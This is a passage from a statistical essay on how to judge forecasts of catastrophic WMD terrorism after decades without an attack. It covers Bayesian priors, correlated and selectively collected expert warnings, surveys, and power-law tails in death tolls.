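A limit of 12% a year is very weak, since that rate means a 70% chance of an attack in any decade. It excludes the commission's 14% but narrowly fails to exclude Perry's 11.6%. Excluding Allison's 7.1% would take 42 years without an attack (3/0.071), the same calculation as before. Lowering the limit to 1% a year would take 300 years without an attack.

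The 12% figure is an upper bound, not an estimate of the true rate. The 95% means that if the true rate were 12% or higher, at least 95% of 25-year periods would contain an attack. It does not mean that there is a 95% chance the true rate is below 12%. That chance depends on how probable a rate below 12% was before anyone looked at the record, which the rule of three does not take into account.

### Putting a probability on the next ten years

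A planner usually wants a single estimate for the next decade. Getting one from the record requires a prior, which is a distribution of belief over all possible attack rates before seeing the data. The standard choice is the gamma distribution, which gives a rate r weight proportional to r^(a−1) e^(−br), where a and b are positive numbers the analyst chooses.

This distribution is popular because it is easy to update. If attacks come at random at a steady rate, the number in a given period follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution, and the probability of seeing n attacks in T years is proportional to r^n e^(−rT). Multiplying this by the prior gives r^(a+n−1) e^(−(b+T)r). That is another gamma distribution, with a + n in place of a and b + T in place of b. In effect, a is a number of attacks that the analyst counts before the record begins, and b is a number of years of watching.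 The average rate after the update is (a + n)/(b + T), and the chance of at least one attack in the next t years is:

1 − [(b + T)/(b + T + t)]^(a+n)

For the quiet record, n is 0 and T is 25. People who want to claim no particular knowledge commonly use one of two priors. A flat prior, with a = 1 and b = 0, gives equal weight to equal ranges of the rate. The chance of an attack in the next ten years is then 1 − 25/35, or 29%. The statistician Harold Jeffreys designed the Jeffreys prior, with a = 1/2 and b = 0, so that the answer would not depend on whether the analyst works with the rate itself or with, say, its logarithm. With this prior, the chance is 1 − √(25/35), or 15%.

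Both calculations use the same record, but one answer is nearly twice the other. The average rate is a/25, and because no attacks occurred, the numerator comes entirely from the prior. An analyst who counts one imaginary attack gets 4% a year, and an analyst who counts half of one gets 2%. That choice would hardly matter if there had been 50 real attacks, because the numerators would then be 51 and 50.5.

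Neither prior is a reasonable description of ignorance here. Before any data come in, both imply that an attack is practically certain within the next ten years, and even within the next ten minutes, which nobody believes. It is also unclear which quantity should have the flat prior. Giving equal weight to every ten-year probability from 0 to 100% sounds just as neutral, but it produces 22% instead of 29%.

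For the same record and prior, the formulas also give the same answer for any kind of event. Downes and Hobbs use an invasion by hostile aliens as an example of a risk for which relevant data do not exist. Someone who began watching the sky 25 years ago and adopted the Jeffreys prior would now have to put the chance of an invasion in the next ten years at 15%. Anyone who objects that the Earth went uninvaded for a long time before that, or that there are other reasons to think invasions unlikely, is using knowledge from outside the formula. Such knowledge matters for terrorism as well: Aum Shinrikyo's failures, the difficulty of obtaining nuclear material, and how few groups have tried.

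The model is more useful when it starts from beliefs people actually held. In the next table, a = 1 except for the Jeffreys prior, and b is chosen to match each person's original ten-year forecast.

| Prior | a | b | Ten-year chance at the start | Ten-year chance after 25 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 1 | 0 | Practically certain | 29% |
| Jeffreys | 1/2 | 0 | Practically certain | 15% |
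| Allison's forecast | 1 | 9.6 | 51% | 22% |
| Kristof's forecast | 1 | 40 | 20% | 13% |
| The sceptic's forecast | 1 | 990 | 1% | 0.98% |

Allison's estimate falls by more than half, while the sceptic's barely moves because the sceptic already expected no attack. The gap between them narrows from a factor of 51 to about 23.

These results depend on the shape of the prior as well as its average. The sceptic in the table is as confident that the rate is low as someone who had already watched for 990 years. Another sceptic might think there was a 2% chance that Allison was right and a 98% chance that terrorists could never do it. This person's forecast also starts at 1%, but falls to about 0.2% after 25 quiet years. Two people can therefore give the same forecast but learn different amounts from the same history, so it helps to ask forecasters how sure they are of their numbers.

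People tend to be too sure of their estimates. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) describes an experiment in which Alpert and Raiffa asked people for ranges that should contain the true value of some quantity 98% of the time. The true values fell outside the ranges 41% of the time, and 23% of the time after a round of feedback. If terrorism experts are similarly overconfident, both Allison and the sceptic should hold their priors less firmly and update more on the decades without a catastrophic attack.

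### Checking a model of something that has never happened

The arithmetic takes each forecast as given, so it cannot show whether the reasoning behind the forecast was good. The Defense Department raised that question in 2009, when it asked JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, whether scientific models could anticipate terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction. JASON's *Rare Events* (2009) found no credible method of doing so. Its central objection is that a predictive model should be validated before anyone relies on it, which is impossible for an event that has not occurred. Even if a model were correct, nobody could tell until the attack had happened.

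Some social scientists had replied to this kind of criticism that they aimed to understand rough probabilities, and that reliable prediction was the wrong standard. JASON rejected this defense because many models in the natural sciences also predict only probabilities, and scientists still test them. It also rejected the argument that the danger was too urgent for normal scientific standards, because the danger would last a long time.

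JASON did see one possible approach, which was to test a model on small, frequent attacks and then extrapolate to large ones. It illustrated this with a curve that Clauset and colleagues had fitted to deaths in terrorist attacks between 1968 and 2006. The data included 9,101 attacks that killed at least one person, or about 240 a year. At that rate, the curve implied roughly a 7% chance of another attack on the scale of September 11 somewhere in the world in the next ten years.

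That is about 0.7% a year, a tenth of Allison's rate, although it covers attacks with any weapon. Unlike his figure, it comes from data that other people can check. But JASON then pointed out weaknesses in its own example. The estimate assumes that the frequency of attacks stays constant and that one curve describes every kind of attack, although different weapons produce different patterns of deaths. Most seriously, it could badly underestimate a type of attack that kills very many people but is too rare to have appeared in the data. JASON's example was an attack with a terrorist nuclear weapon. The extrapolation is therefore least trustworthy for the attacks that the forecasters were warning about. A quiet decade would also do little to test it, since the chance of one under the model is 93%.

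Forecasters are much easier to judge when they make many short-term predictions, as earthquake warnings in China show. Chinese authorities predicted a large earthquake at Haicheng in the 1970s, then failed to predict the 1976 earthquake that killed a quarter of a million people. JASON reports that more than 30 widely publicised warnings followed in the late 1990s and that none proved accurate. The evacuations and lost business were so expensive that the government introduced penalties for inaccurate warnings. If each warning had an independent 50% chance of being right, the probability of 30 misses in a row would be about one in a billion. There are far fewer warnings of WMD terrorism, and their probabilities of being wrong cannot be multiplied in this way because the warnings cover many of the same years.

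Downes and Hobbs go further than JASON and argue that a number for the overall likelihood of nuclear terrorism is misleading. They distinguish between counting how often something has happened, which is impossible here, and stating a degree of belief informed by the frequencies of similar events. The second method works well when the events are similar enough, as they are for common diseases. Downes and Hobbs think the events available for comparison with nuclear terrorism are too different for any analyst, however expert, to use this method well, and they borrow the term "virtual risk" for such dangers.

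Downes and Hobbs's best example is Matthew Bunn's model. Bunn put the chance that a terrorist group would try to buy nuclear material on the black market at about 30% a year, and the chance that an attempt would succeed at 20%. He based these figures on attempts by Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda. Downes and Hobbs point out that this is a sample of two, and that neither group succeeded. Bunn acknowledged the limitation. At his overall rate of just over 3% a year, the probability of 25 years without an attack is about 42%, so the record cannot show that he was wrong.

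Downes and Hobbs also object to the structure of such models. Bunn's model is an event tree, which breaks an attack into a chain of steps and multiplies their probabilities. Engineers developed the method for nuclear reactors, but terrorists, unlike reactor parts, adapt to defences. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings fell, but terrorist groups turned to hostage-taking and assassination, which killed as many civilians. Downes and Hobbs add that an event tree needs the probability of each terrorist decision as an input, even though the analyst is trying to predict those decisions.

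These are good reasons to distrust any precise figure, but some figures are still worse than others. After 25 years without a catastrophic attack, 14% a year is a much worse estimate than 1%, and we can tell this without a theory of how terrorists make decisions. The argument for distrust is much stronger for low estimates, because choosing between 1% a year and one in three billion depends almost entirely on judgement.

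The cryptographer Martin Hellman is more hopeful. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, he argues that analysts can estimate the probability of a catastrophe that has not yet occurred by studying the sequences of events that could lead to it. He also has a simpler method for his own subject, nuclear war. According to the National Academies, he starts with a risk of 1% a day, which is clearly too high because we would not expect to survive the year, and a risk of one in a million per year, which he considers clearly too low. He moves the two bounds towards each other by factors of ten until he reaches values he cannot easily rule out, and settles on about 1% a year, give or take a factor of ten.

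Hellman gets his upper bound on the risk of nuclear war from the years that have passed without one. If the risk were 1% a day, the chance of getting through a year without a war would be under 3%. He gets his lower bound from near misses such as the Cuban missile crisis. Nuclear terrorism has no comparable near miss, so his method would give a reasonable upper bound on its risk but a weak lower one. The National Academies thought the approach worth investigating but noted that nobody had tested it widely.

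The National Academies found "a fundamental lack of direct evidence" about nuclear terrorism and concluded that expert opinion is often all there is, so it matters which experts to believe. Forecasters' scores over many questions show who is more accurate, but the National Academies doubted that there had been enough nuclear events to score them this way. Experts can instead be graded on questions whose answers are known or soon will be, with more weight given to those who do well. Studies in fields from volcanology to banking have found that this usually improves on a simple average, and it often leaves some experts with no weight at all. It shares the weakness that Downes and Hobbs identified, since good judgement about volcanoes or share prices may not carry over to terrorists with nuclear weapons.

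The reviews agree that narrower questions are easier to answer. The National Academies thought it unclear whether an estimate of the overall risk is much use to policymakers, given its uncertainty, but saw value in estimating how likely a particular border detector is to detect a given amount of radiation. Downes and Hobbs still recommend building models, mainly to find out where people disagree. Bunn and a sceptic could argue for years about whether the risk is 3% a year or a thousandth of that. If the sceptic accepts Bunn's 30% chance that a group will try to buy material and disputes only his 20% chance that it will succeed, they can at least examine the known cases of theft and smuggling.

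## Many warnings, one history: dependence and selection

If twenty experts predict a nuclear attack in the same decade and none comes, their misses are no stronger evidence that the danger was small than a single miss would be. Suppose each expert gave a 51% chance of an attack. Because all twenty were forecasting the same decade, either they all miss or none of them does. If the chance really was 51%, they would all miss 49% of the time, as often as a single expert would. Someone who treated the misses as independent would raise 0.49 to the twentieth power, get about one in 1.6 million, and wrongly conclude that 51% was absurd.

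The real forecasts overlap nearly as much. The periods covered by Allison, Perry, Lugar's experts and the commission add up to 31 years, but they span only about 11 calendar years. At Allison's rate of 7.1% a year, the probability of no attack is 11% over 31 years and 46% over 11. The evidence about the danger is the number of calendar years without an attack, and more predictions about the same years don't add to it.

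The number of forecasts matters more when the question is how good the forecasters are. One person's high estimate may be a personal quirk. If several people with different information and methods all give high estimates, and nothing happens, the fault more probably lies with the profession. How much each extra forecaster adds depends on how closely their errors move together. For estimating a group's average error, n forecasts are worth only this many independent ones:

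n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between any two forecasters' errors, which the formula assumes is the same for every pair. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. With ρ at 0.2, twenty forecasts are worth about four independent ones. With ρ at 0.5, they are worth 1.9, and even a thousand would be worth slightly less than two. There are too few scorable forecasts of WMD terrorism to measure ρ, but it is probably high, because the forecasters were predicting the same outcome and also read, polled and quoted one another.

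### Who was quoting whom

*A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics* (Allison 2009) defends Allison's position partly by citing people who agreed with him. It lists Garwin's estimate of 20% a year, Bunn's model, the average answer in Lugar's survey, Perry's view that Allison's own book underestimated the risk, Warren Buffett's view that an attack was inevitable, and the conclusion of the Commission on the Prevention of WMD Proliferation and Terrorism. These views were less independent than they appear. Allison was one of the 85 people who answered Lugar's survey, and he sat on the commission. Buffett had named Allison's book the "book of the year" at his company's annual meeting.

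*WMD Panel Releases Report to Congress*, from Harvard's Belfer Center, notes that the commission's chairman, Bob Graham, had also been a senior fellow at the center, which Allison directed. The commission drew on more than Allison's views, since it had eight members besides him and interviewed over 250 officials and experts in six months. Still, a reader who treats the book, the survey and the commission as three independent judgements counts Allison's view three times.

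Allison also pointed out that Bunn's model gives a ten-year probability of 29%, "identical" to the survey average. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two estimates were not reached separately. Bunn's article on the model cites the survey, and the survey's list of recommended reading includes an earlier report by Bunn. Both facts appear in a re-analysis of the survey by researchers at Johns Hopkins University, *Constructing an Elicitation on the Risks of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (Booker, Baxter and Scouras, 2024). They don't show that Bunn chose his inputs to match the survey.

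The survey was then cited so often that it looked like many surveys. Booker and colleagues found 119 documents that cited it between 2005 and the middle of 2023, and judged that 105 of them used its results without serious criticism, although Lugar had warned that it was not a scientific poll. Some documents also misreported the results. In their appendix, Baxter, Booker and Scouras (2024) reproduce a headline from the environmental group Bellona that announced a 70% chance of "a nuclear terrorist act", when Lugar's 70% covered every kind of WMD attack, including dirty bombs. Sceptics made mistakes too. In *Just You Wait!*, Shermer (2016) described the survey's 29.2% as the odds of a terrorist nuclear detonation on American soil, although the question had asked about a nuclear attack by anyone, anywhere.

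### Mueller's list

The largest collection of failed warnings is *Terror predictions*, which Mueller compiled with contributions from Ezra Schricker. The May 2012 version has 69 entries, each a quotation with a date and a source. Most of the entries have little to do with WMD, so the record of failed WMD warnings is smaller than the collection's length suggests.

| Kind of entry | Number |
|---|---|
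| Names a nuclear, biological, chemical or radiological weapon, with a deadline and odds that convert to a number | 4 |
| Names such a weapon, with looser odds or a looser deadline | 4 |
| Names such a weapon, but lacks a usable deadline or odds | 9 |
| Threats by al-Qaeda's leaders and spokesmen | 6 |
| Everything else, mostly warnings of ordinary or unspecified attacks | 46 |

The boundaries between rows are a matter of judgement. The second row, for example, includes Negroponte's "high probability" of an attempted attack within two years. Four of the six threats came from Osama bin Laden, and threats are a poor guide to what the person making them expects to happen. The last row includes three estimates of how many al-Qaeda members were living in the United States, and an October 2001 exchange in which a television host asked two senators what bin Laden would be for Halloween and both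 answered "Dead." It also includes the sceptic Russell Seitz's suggestion in 2004 that the September 11 attacks might have been too surprising to repeat.

The four entries in the first row are President Clinton's 100% prediction, Allison's book, Perry's estimate of an even chance, and Lugar's survey. The anthrax letters arguably fulfilled Clinton's prediction. That leaves three failed forecasts of WMD attacks that are easy to score, and Allison contributed to two of them. The list omits the commission's 2008 prediction and Garwin's testimony, both of which would have strengthened Mueller's case.

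The Dutch terrorism scholar Edwin Bakker also criticised the vagueness of terrorism forecasts, in a 2012 article that called for a more systematic approach. Critics should not count such vague forecasts as misses.

Even the warnings of ordinary attacks are far from independent. Seven entries quote one terrorism specialist, Bruce Hoffman. Another seven concern an attack around the American election of 2004, so all seven went unfulfilled when that campaign season passed without one. Five date from July 2007, when the homeland security secretary, Michael Chertoff, said he had a "gut feeling" that the risk was higher that summer. Two of the other four cite his warnings to support their own.

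A more serious problem is how the entries were collected. In January 2012 Mueller asked readers for suggestions at the end of a National Interest blog post, *New Year Brings Good News on Terrorism*, subtitled "Experts Wrong Again". Such a request will mostly bring in warnings that failed. Suppose that experts issue 100 warnings and ten come true. Someone collecting failures could list up to 90 and someone collecting successes could list ten, but no one could work out the 10% success rate from either list alone. A long list of failures would be almost as easy to compile if half of all warnings came true, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1.

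Mueller included at least one prediction that arguably came true. In February 2010 Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, told senators that al-Qaeda and its affiliates had made it a priority to attempt a large attack in the United States within six months. On 1 May a man trained by the Pakistani Taliban left a car bomb in Times Square, where it failed to explode. Because Blair had predicted an attempt, a fair judge might well count his prediction as correct.

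But only four of the entries predate 2001, so the list largely misses warnings made in the years just before the September 11 attacks. A list compiled to defend such warnings would start with those years. In September 1999, a national security commission led by the former senators Gary Hart and Warren Rudman predicted that Americans would "likely die on American soil, possibly in large numbers" within the next quarter century. Two years later, hijackers killed almost 3,000 people. Mueller's list does include Hart and Rudman, but for a newspaper article they co-wrote in December 2004.

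Such a list would also contain failed reassurances. In his 2009 reply to Mueller, Allison quoted the terrorism expert Brian Jenkins, who wrote in 1975 that terrorists wanted "a lot of people watching, not a lot of people dead", a view he later revised. Allison also quoted officials who admitted that Aum Shinrikyo had not been "on anybody's radar screen" before it attacked the Tokyo subway.

This second list would be no better as a sample. The Hart-Rudman prediction had a long deadline and gave no number, and the commission expected terrorists to use weapons of mass destruction, whereas the hijackers used airliners. Anyone who chose it today would do so because of the 2001 attacks. But the list does show that the conclusion that "the experts are always wrong" depends on which predictions someone collects.

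### Choosing the forecasters first

The remedy is to choose the people and the questions before the outcome is known, and then count every answer. Lugar's survey meets that standard. He sent out 132 questionnaires in late 2004 and early 2005, hoped for at least 50 replies and received 85. He left out officials serving in the administration, recruited from both the right and the left, and approached several dozen foreign experts. He published the respondents' names but not who gave which answer, so they could be candid without being quoted. Respondents could skip any question.

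This design prevents anyone from picking respondents because they turned out to be wrong, but the respondents could still have been unusually worried. Lugar, who had co-written the main American programme for securing Soviet weapons, picked them himself. Of the 84 who answered a question about their own country's spending on preventing the spread of such weapons, 79% thought it too low and nobody thought it too high. Lugar telephoned some people who had not replied, but 47 of the 132 never took part, and they may have been less worried.

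The spread of the answers matters more than the average, though far fewer people have quoted it. For a nuclear attack within five years, 39% of respondents put the risk at 5% or less, while nine people put it at 50% or more. For a chemical attack within ten years, three experts answered 0% and three answered 100%. The respondents had much the same public information, so their disagreement suggests that it left the risks largely uncertain.

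Booker and colleagues also report that 13 of the 79 answers about a nuclear attack within ten years fell between 50% and 59%, with only one in the band just below and one in the band just above. Many of those 13 probably wrote 50%. People often say "fifty-fifty" when they mean they have no idea, and Perry's even chance, Allison's 51% and the commission's "more likely than not" are all at or near 50%. If some of these figures express ignorance more than a considered estimate, converting them to annual rates makes them look more precise than they were meant to be.

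Lugar's combined figures, 50% over five years and 70% over ten for a WMD attack of any kind, are harder to interpret. He warned that they could not be derived by simply compounding the separate risks, because those risks are not independent, but he did not explain how he got them. Booker and colleagues could not reproduce them from any combination of means or medians. They noticed that when the answers about all four weapons are put on one chart, the number of answers drops after the 50–59% band for five years and after the 70–79% band for ten, and suggested that this might explain Lugar's figures.

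A simpler possibility is that Lugar compounded the medians anyway and rounded up. If the risks were independent, the ten-year medians for nuclear, biological, chemical and dirty-bomb attacks would give this chance of at least one attack:

1 − (0.80 × 0.80 × 0.85 × 0.60) = 67%

The same calculation for five years gives 48%. Using means instead of medians gives 80% for ten years and 61% for five. If instead the other attacks happened only when a dirty bomb attack did, the combined ten-year risk would be 40%, the same as for a dirty bomb alone. Assumptions about dependence can therefore double the combined risk even if the experts' estimates for each weapon stay the same.

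Booker and colleagues also used the years without an attack to assess the respondents. As an illustration, they treated the whole spread of answers as a prior and updated it on one ten-year period without a nuclear attack, which lowered the average from 29.2% to 23.2%. This is the right way to handle the dependence, because it treats the 79 answers as a description of what experts believed and the decade as a single observation.

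Elsewhere they are too harsh on the respondents. They calculate the chance of four quiet five-year periods at each level of risk, and conclude that most respondents should have answered 10% or less. But in their table, a five-year risk of 15% still gives a 52% chance of 20 quiet years, and a risk of 25% gives 32%. Only the answers above 50% look clearly bad, because at those levels the chance is 4% or less.

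The other large survey covered attacks with any weapon. In March and April 2006, Foreign Policy magazine and the Center for American Progress, a think tank, asked 116 foreign policy experts how likely another attack on the scale of September 11 was in the United States by the end of 2011. More than three-quarters had worked in government. In the breakdown Mueller reproduces, 9% answered "certain", 29% "very likely", 41% "somewhat likely", 16% "somewhat unlikely", 5% "very unlikely" and none "no chance".

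The first three groups add up to 79%, which Mueller called an "error rate" when the deadline passed. That is unfair to the largest group, who chose "somewhat likely". If that means a 60% chance of an attack, they also saw a 40% chance of no attack. The years without an attack refuted only the 9% who were certain there would be one.

The survey is still worrying for anyone who trusts experts. If the five answers, from "certain" to "very unlikely", mean 100%, 85%, 60%, 35% and 10%, the average is 64%, or about 18% a year, two and a half times the rate in Allison's book. Alarm was the usual view among prominent experts in 2006, so the survey does not support the idea that Mueller had to search for a few unusually alarmed people.

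Ordinary forecasters were alarmed too. In June 2016 the forecasting site Metaculus opened a set of questions about biological threats. In one, *Pandemic series* (2016), 81 users gave a 32% chance of an attack with a genetically engineered virus by 2020, which implies about 11% a year. In another, 91 users gave a 29% chance that a terrorist group would reportedly obtain a viable sample of a bioweapon. They also gave a 15% chance of a reported theft of a potential bioterror agent in the United States, and a 5% chance of a bioterror attack against crops or livestock. None of these things happened by the deadline.

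The four probabilities add up to only 0.81, so the forecasters expected less than one event in total. If the questions were independent, the chance that none of the four events would happen was 0.68 × 0.71 × 0.85 × 0.95, or 39%. It was probably somewhat higher, because the questions overlap in time and subject. The series is therefore weak evidence about whether its users exaggerate. A user named Anthony also asked in the series about a "devastating" bioterror attack by 2025. The median forecast from 131 forecasters was 15%, and no such attack occurred by the deadline. The next test is Metaculus' *Will synthetic biological weapons infect 100 people by 2030?* (2019), which stood at 25% in late 2025.

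### The rewards for warning and for mocking

Experts and officials have reasons to sound more worried than they are. Michael Sheehan, a former deputy director for counterterrorism in New York City, said that "it's always safer to predict the worst", because nobody holds the exaggerators to account if nothing happens. Suppose an official would suffer 99 times as much from staying silent before an attack as from raising a false alarm. That official does better on average by warning whenever the chance of an attack exceeds 1%. An official who warned exactly at that threshold would be wrong 99 times in 100, even with a perfectly accurate private estimate. A failed warning of this kind is therefore weak evidence of what the official believed. A stated probability of 51% is stronger evidence, because nobody needs to say 51% to recommend caution.

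Money and prestige push the same way. The Wall Street Journal columnist Carl Bialik argued in 2005 that arms experts have a natural bias towards overstating risk, because a greater danger makes their expertise more valuable. The philosopher Michael Huemer suggested that the bias starts earlier, since people who already worry about national security are the likeliest to make a career of it. Gregory Koblentz, a specialist in biological weapons, took up the problem of bias in forecasts of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism in a 2011 article, *Predicting Peril or the Peril of Prediction?*

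Allison's admission that he may have slipped into advocacy fits this account. So does his 2009 claim that, given the consequences, the difference between a 1% and a 20% likelihood was "relatively insignificant" for deciding how to respond. Someone who believes that has little reason to check whether a figure is too high. But he bet his own money on 51%, which is some evidence that he meant it. Incentives also cannot be the whole explanation, since the anonymous answers to Lugar and the forecasts on Metaculus did little for anyone's budget or reputation.

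Sceptics have incentives too. As long as catastrophic attacks are rare, someone who always predicts that none will happen will probably be right for an entire career. Ridicule is also more entertaining to read than a probability distribution. Mueller's post refers throughout to the experts of the 2006 survey as the "Very People", and the Cato Institute, where he was a senior fellow, then declared that "John Mueller was right" and that those still transfixed by terrorism might now fear his mockery. Cato conceded that being right so far did not prove what would happen next.

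Mueller mocked the forecasters, but he also had a good argument that did not depend on anyone's missed forecast. No terrorist attack before September 11, or in the four and a half years between it and the survey, had been nearly as destructive, so experts had weak grounds for treating it as typical of future attacks. Shermer was less consistent. He summed up the forecasters' excuse as "just you wait", but he also credited intelligence agents with having prevented terrorists' nuclear plans. If they did, the danger was real and the forecasters were wrong mainly about the defences.

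### Could the quiet be an illusion of survival?

Another kind of selection affects the record of events that would kill everyone, such as the impact of a giant asteroid. Anyone alive to ask how often such an event has happened will find that it never has, however likely it was, so they can't use that record to judge the danger. Philosophers call this an observer-selection effect.

It barely matters for WMD terrorism. Let p be the chance of an attack in a given period and f the fraction of possible observers the attack would kill. One simple correction counts each history in proportion to the people left to look back on it. The probability that such a person sees a quiet record is then:

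(1 − p) / (1 − pf)

This equals 1 when f is 1, whatever the value of p, and the ordinary 1 − p when f is 0. Allison estimated that a nuclear explosion in Midtown Manhattan at noon on a working day would kill half a million people, or about 0.006% of the world's population. With p at 51%, the correction raises the probability of a quiet decade from 49% to 49.002%. Billions of people would have survived such an attack and known about it, so the absence of any memory of one is real evidence. Even for a deliberately caused pandemic that killed a tenth of humanity, the probability would rise only to about 52%.

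## Why a quiet record says less about very large attacks

Decades without a catastrophic attack are much stronger evidence about how often such attacks happen than about how many people terrorism will kill in the long run, because a few huge attacks account for a large share of the deaths. In the data JASON used, the destruction of the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001 caused about 7% of all deaths. A record that ended the day before would have missed those deaths, with no sign that anything was missing.

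### Power laws

Adult heights stay close to their average, but city populations vary far more. Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, use the 600 largest American cities as an example. Those cities averaged about 166,000 people, but New York had eight million. If city sizes followed a normal distribution, the bell curve that describes heights, the largest city would have had about 780,000 people. Conversely, if American heights followed a power law with roughly today's average, one person would be as tall as the Empire State Building and 180 million would be 17 centimetres tall.

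A power law is the simplest distribution with a heavy tail. For attacks that kill at least m people, it gives the chance that an attack kills x or more as:

P(X ≥ x) = (x/m)^(−k)

The number k is the tail exponent, and a lower exponent means a heavier tail. With k at 1.4, attacks that kill at least 1,000 people are 25 times rarer than attacks that kill at least 100, and attacks that kill at least 10,000 are 25 times rarer again. Papers on terrorism usually report the exponent for the chance of exactly x deaths, which is higher by one, so their 2.4 corresponds to 1.4 here.

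When k is above 1, the curve implies that the average attack kills mk/(k − 1) people and that attacks larger than x account for a fraction (x/m)^(1−k) of all expected deaths. If k is 1 or less, the curve's average is infinite. That cannot be literally true of deaths, but it indicates that the average from any finite record will not be stable.

Suppose there have been 1,000 attacks that each killed at least ten people, and the tail exponent is 1.4. The median death toll of the largest attack is then about 1,800. Attacks larger than that account for an eighth of expected deaths, but a typical record contains none of them. With an exponent of 1.1, the median rises to about 7,400, and attacks larger than that account for about half of expected deaths.

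| Tail exponent | True average deaths per attack | Typical largest of 1,000 attacks | Share of expected deaths from larger attacks | Typical average in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 110 | 1% | 15 |
| 1.4 | 35 | 1,800 | 13% | 32 |
| 1.1 | 110 | 7,400 | 52% | 61 |

The average harm in a single record is probably below the true average, even though the estimate is unbiased in the usual sense. Across thousands of separate records, the averages would centre on the true one. But a few records would contain an extremely large attack that pushed their averages far above it, so most of the others would have to fall below. With an exponent of 1.4, about 70% of long records have an average below the true one, and with an exponent of 1.1, about 90% do. We have only one record, and we can't tell from it how much it underestimates the harm.

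### The curve for terrorism

The toy example's exponent of 1.4 is close to the tail exponent of 1.38 that Clauset and colleagues found for terrorism. They fitted the power law only to the 547 attacks that killed at least 12 people in a database of attacks worldwide since 1968. The database counts each target in each city on each day as a separate event, so September 11 appears as three. The pattern persisted after the end of the Cold War and held, with different exponents, for attacks with explosives, guns, knives and fire. The researchers concluded that the largest attacks did not need a different kind of explanation from the small ones.

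If that is right, the size of the September 11 attack should not have been a great surprise. Clauset and Woodard tested this in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012). They took 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and removed the one on New York, which killed 2,749 people by their count. The largest remaining attack was a set of truck bombs that killed about 500 people in Sinjar, Iraq, in August 2007. They then used the reduced data to estimate the probability of at least one attack as large as the one they had removed.

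A rough calculation starts with the 994 attacks that killed at least ten people. With an exponent of 1.4, each had a (2,749/10)^(−1.4) chance, or about 0.04%, of killing 2,749 or more. The expected number of such attacks is 0.38, so the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.38), or 32%.

To allow for uncertainty about the curve, Clauset and Woodard drew a new set of attacks at random from the real ones, with repeats allowed, then refitted the curve and recalculated the probability. They did this 10,000 times. The power law gave an average of 30%, or 35% when they also estimated where the tail began. They also tried two curves whose tails eventually fall faster than the power law's. The stretched exponential gave 19%, and the log-normal, under which the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, gave 11%. The 2007 paper had rejected the log-normal, but Clauset and Woodard found too little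 evidence in the data to choose among the three. A second database, with a broader definition of terrorism, gave 53%, with a 90% interval from 12% to 85%.

Their most informative check used only attacks from before 1998. No attack in that record came close to the size of September 11, yet the fitted curve gave a 48% chance of an attack that large over a 40-year period. The figure is probably too high for terrorism in general, because the early data cover mainly international attacks, which have a heavier tail than domestic ones. Still, an analyst in 1998 could have looked at three decades without such an attack and correctly concluded that one was quite likely.

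### How the forecast turned out

Clauset and Woodard also forecast the chance of at least one attack of that size anywhere in the world from 2012 to 2021. The chance depended on how many deadly attacks there would be, so they made separate forecasts for three scenarios: about 400 a year, as in the years around 2000; 2,000 a year, as in 2007; and 10,000 a year, their pessimistic case.

| Deadly attacks per year | Log-normal | Stretched exponential | Power law | Brier score if no attack |
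|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4% | 7% | 12% | 0.002 to 0.01 |
| 2,000 | 19% | 31% | 46% | 0.04 to 0.21 |
| 10,000 | 64% | 82% | 94% | 0.41 to 0.89 |

No such attack happened. The Islamic State came closest in June 2014, when it murdered as many as 1,700 captured recruits at Camp Speicher in Iraq. That August it killed thousands of Yazidis around Sinjar, but the killings were spread over many villages and days, so the database's rules would count them as separate attacks. Terrorism became more common in the middle of the decade, so it would be unfair to score the forecast on its low scenario. The forecast did respectably on the middle scenario, where all three curves gave better than even odds of a quiet decade and even the power law scored better than Allison's 51%.

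The quiet decade did little to show which curve was right. In the middle scenario, it was 81% probable under the log-normal and 54% under the power law, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. The number of attacks matters at least as much as the shape of the tail, and it is the main reason JASON's 7% is so far below the 46% here, even though the two power laws are nearly the same.

Other statisticians doubted that the ranges were wide enough. Cui, Rohe and Zhang (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, ran Clauset and Woodard's code on artificial data for which they knew the true probability. The 90% intervals contained it about 90% of the time in four of six set-ups, but only 64% and 71% of the time in the other two. In one of those two, the method tended to choose too heavy a tail. Cui, Rohe and Zhang were also wary of assuming that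 every death toll is an independent draw from a single distribution that stays the same over time and across the world.

Later work has relaxed that assumption and still finds a heavy tail. *Common Statistical Patterns in Urban Terrorism* (2019) fits a power law to deaths per attack in cities between 2002 and 2014. It also finds that the time until a city's next attack does not depend on how long ago the last one was, so a lull does not mean that another attack is due or that the danger has passed. *Bayesian Modelling of Nonstationary Extreme Values Using a Nonparametric Hawkes Process* (Ross and Markwick, 2026) totals worldwide terrorism deaths for each day from 1968 to 2009 and keeps the worst 5% of days. In their model, one such day makes another more likely soon afterwards.

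Ross and Markwick held back the last five years of data and used the earlier years to predict the worst day in those five. The actual figure, 484 deaths above their cut-off, fell within the 90% interval of 194 to 2,464. But the interval's upper end was almost 13 times its lower end, even though the forecast was about ordinary terrorism and drew on nearly four decades of data.

### Averages that mislead

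Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, argue against trusting the average of a heavy-tailed record. They collected 565 conflicts since the year 1 that each killed more than 3,000 people, and found a tail exponent of about 0.65. An exponent below 1 implies an infinite average death toll. Since no war can kill more people than exist, they rescaled the death tolls so that the world's population mapped to infinity, fitted a heavy-tailed curve to the rescaled data, and converted the result back. This gives a finite average, which they call the "shadow mean".

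With past deaths scaled up to today's population, recorded conflicts above a threshold of 145,000 deaths killed 17.7 million people on average. Their shadow mean, the average implied by the fitted curve, was 36.9 million. Across the thresholds tested, the shadow mean was between 1.9 and 2.9 times the recorded average. It is higher because the curve allows for wars worse than any in the record.

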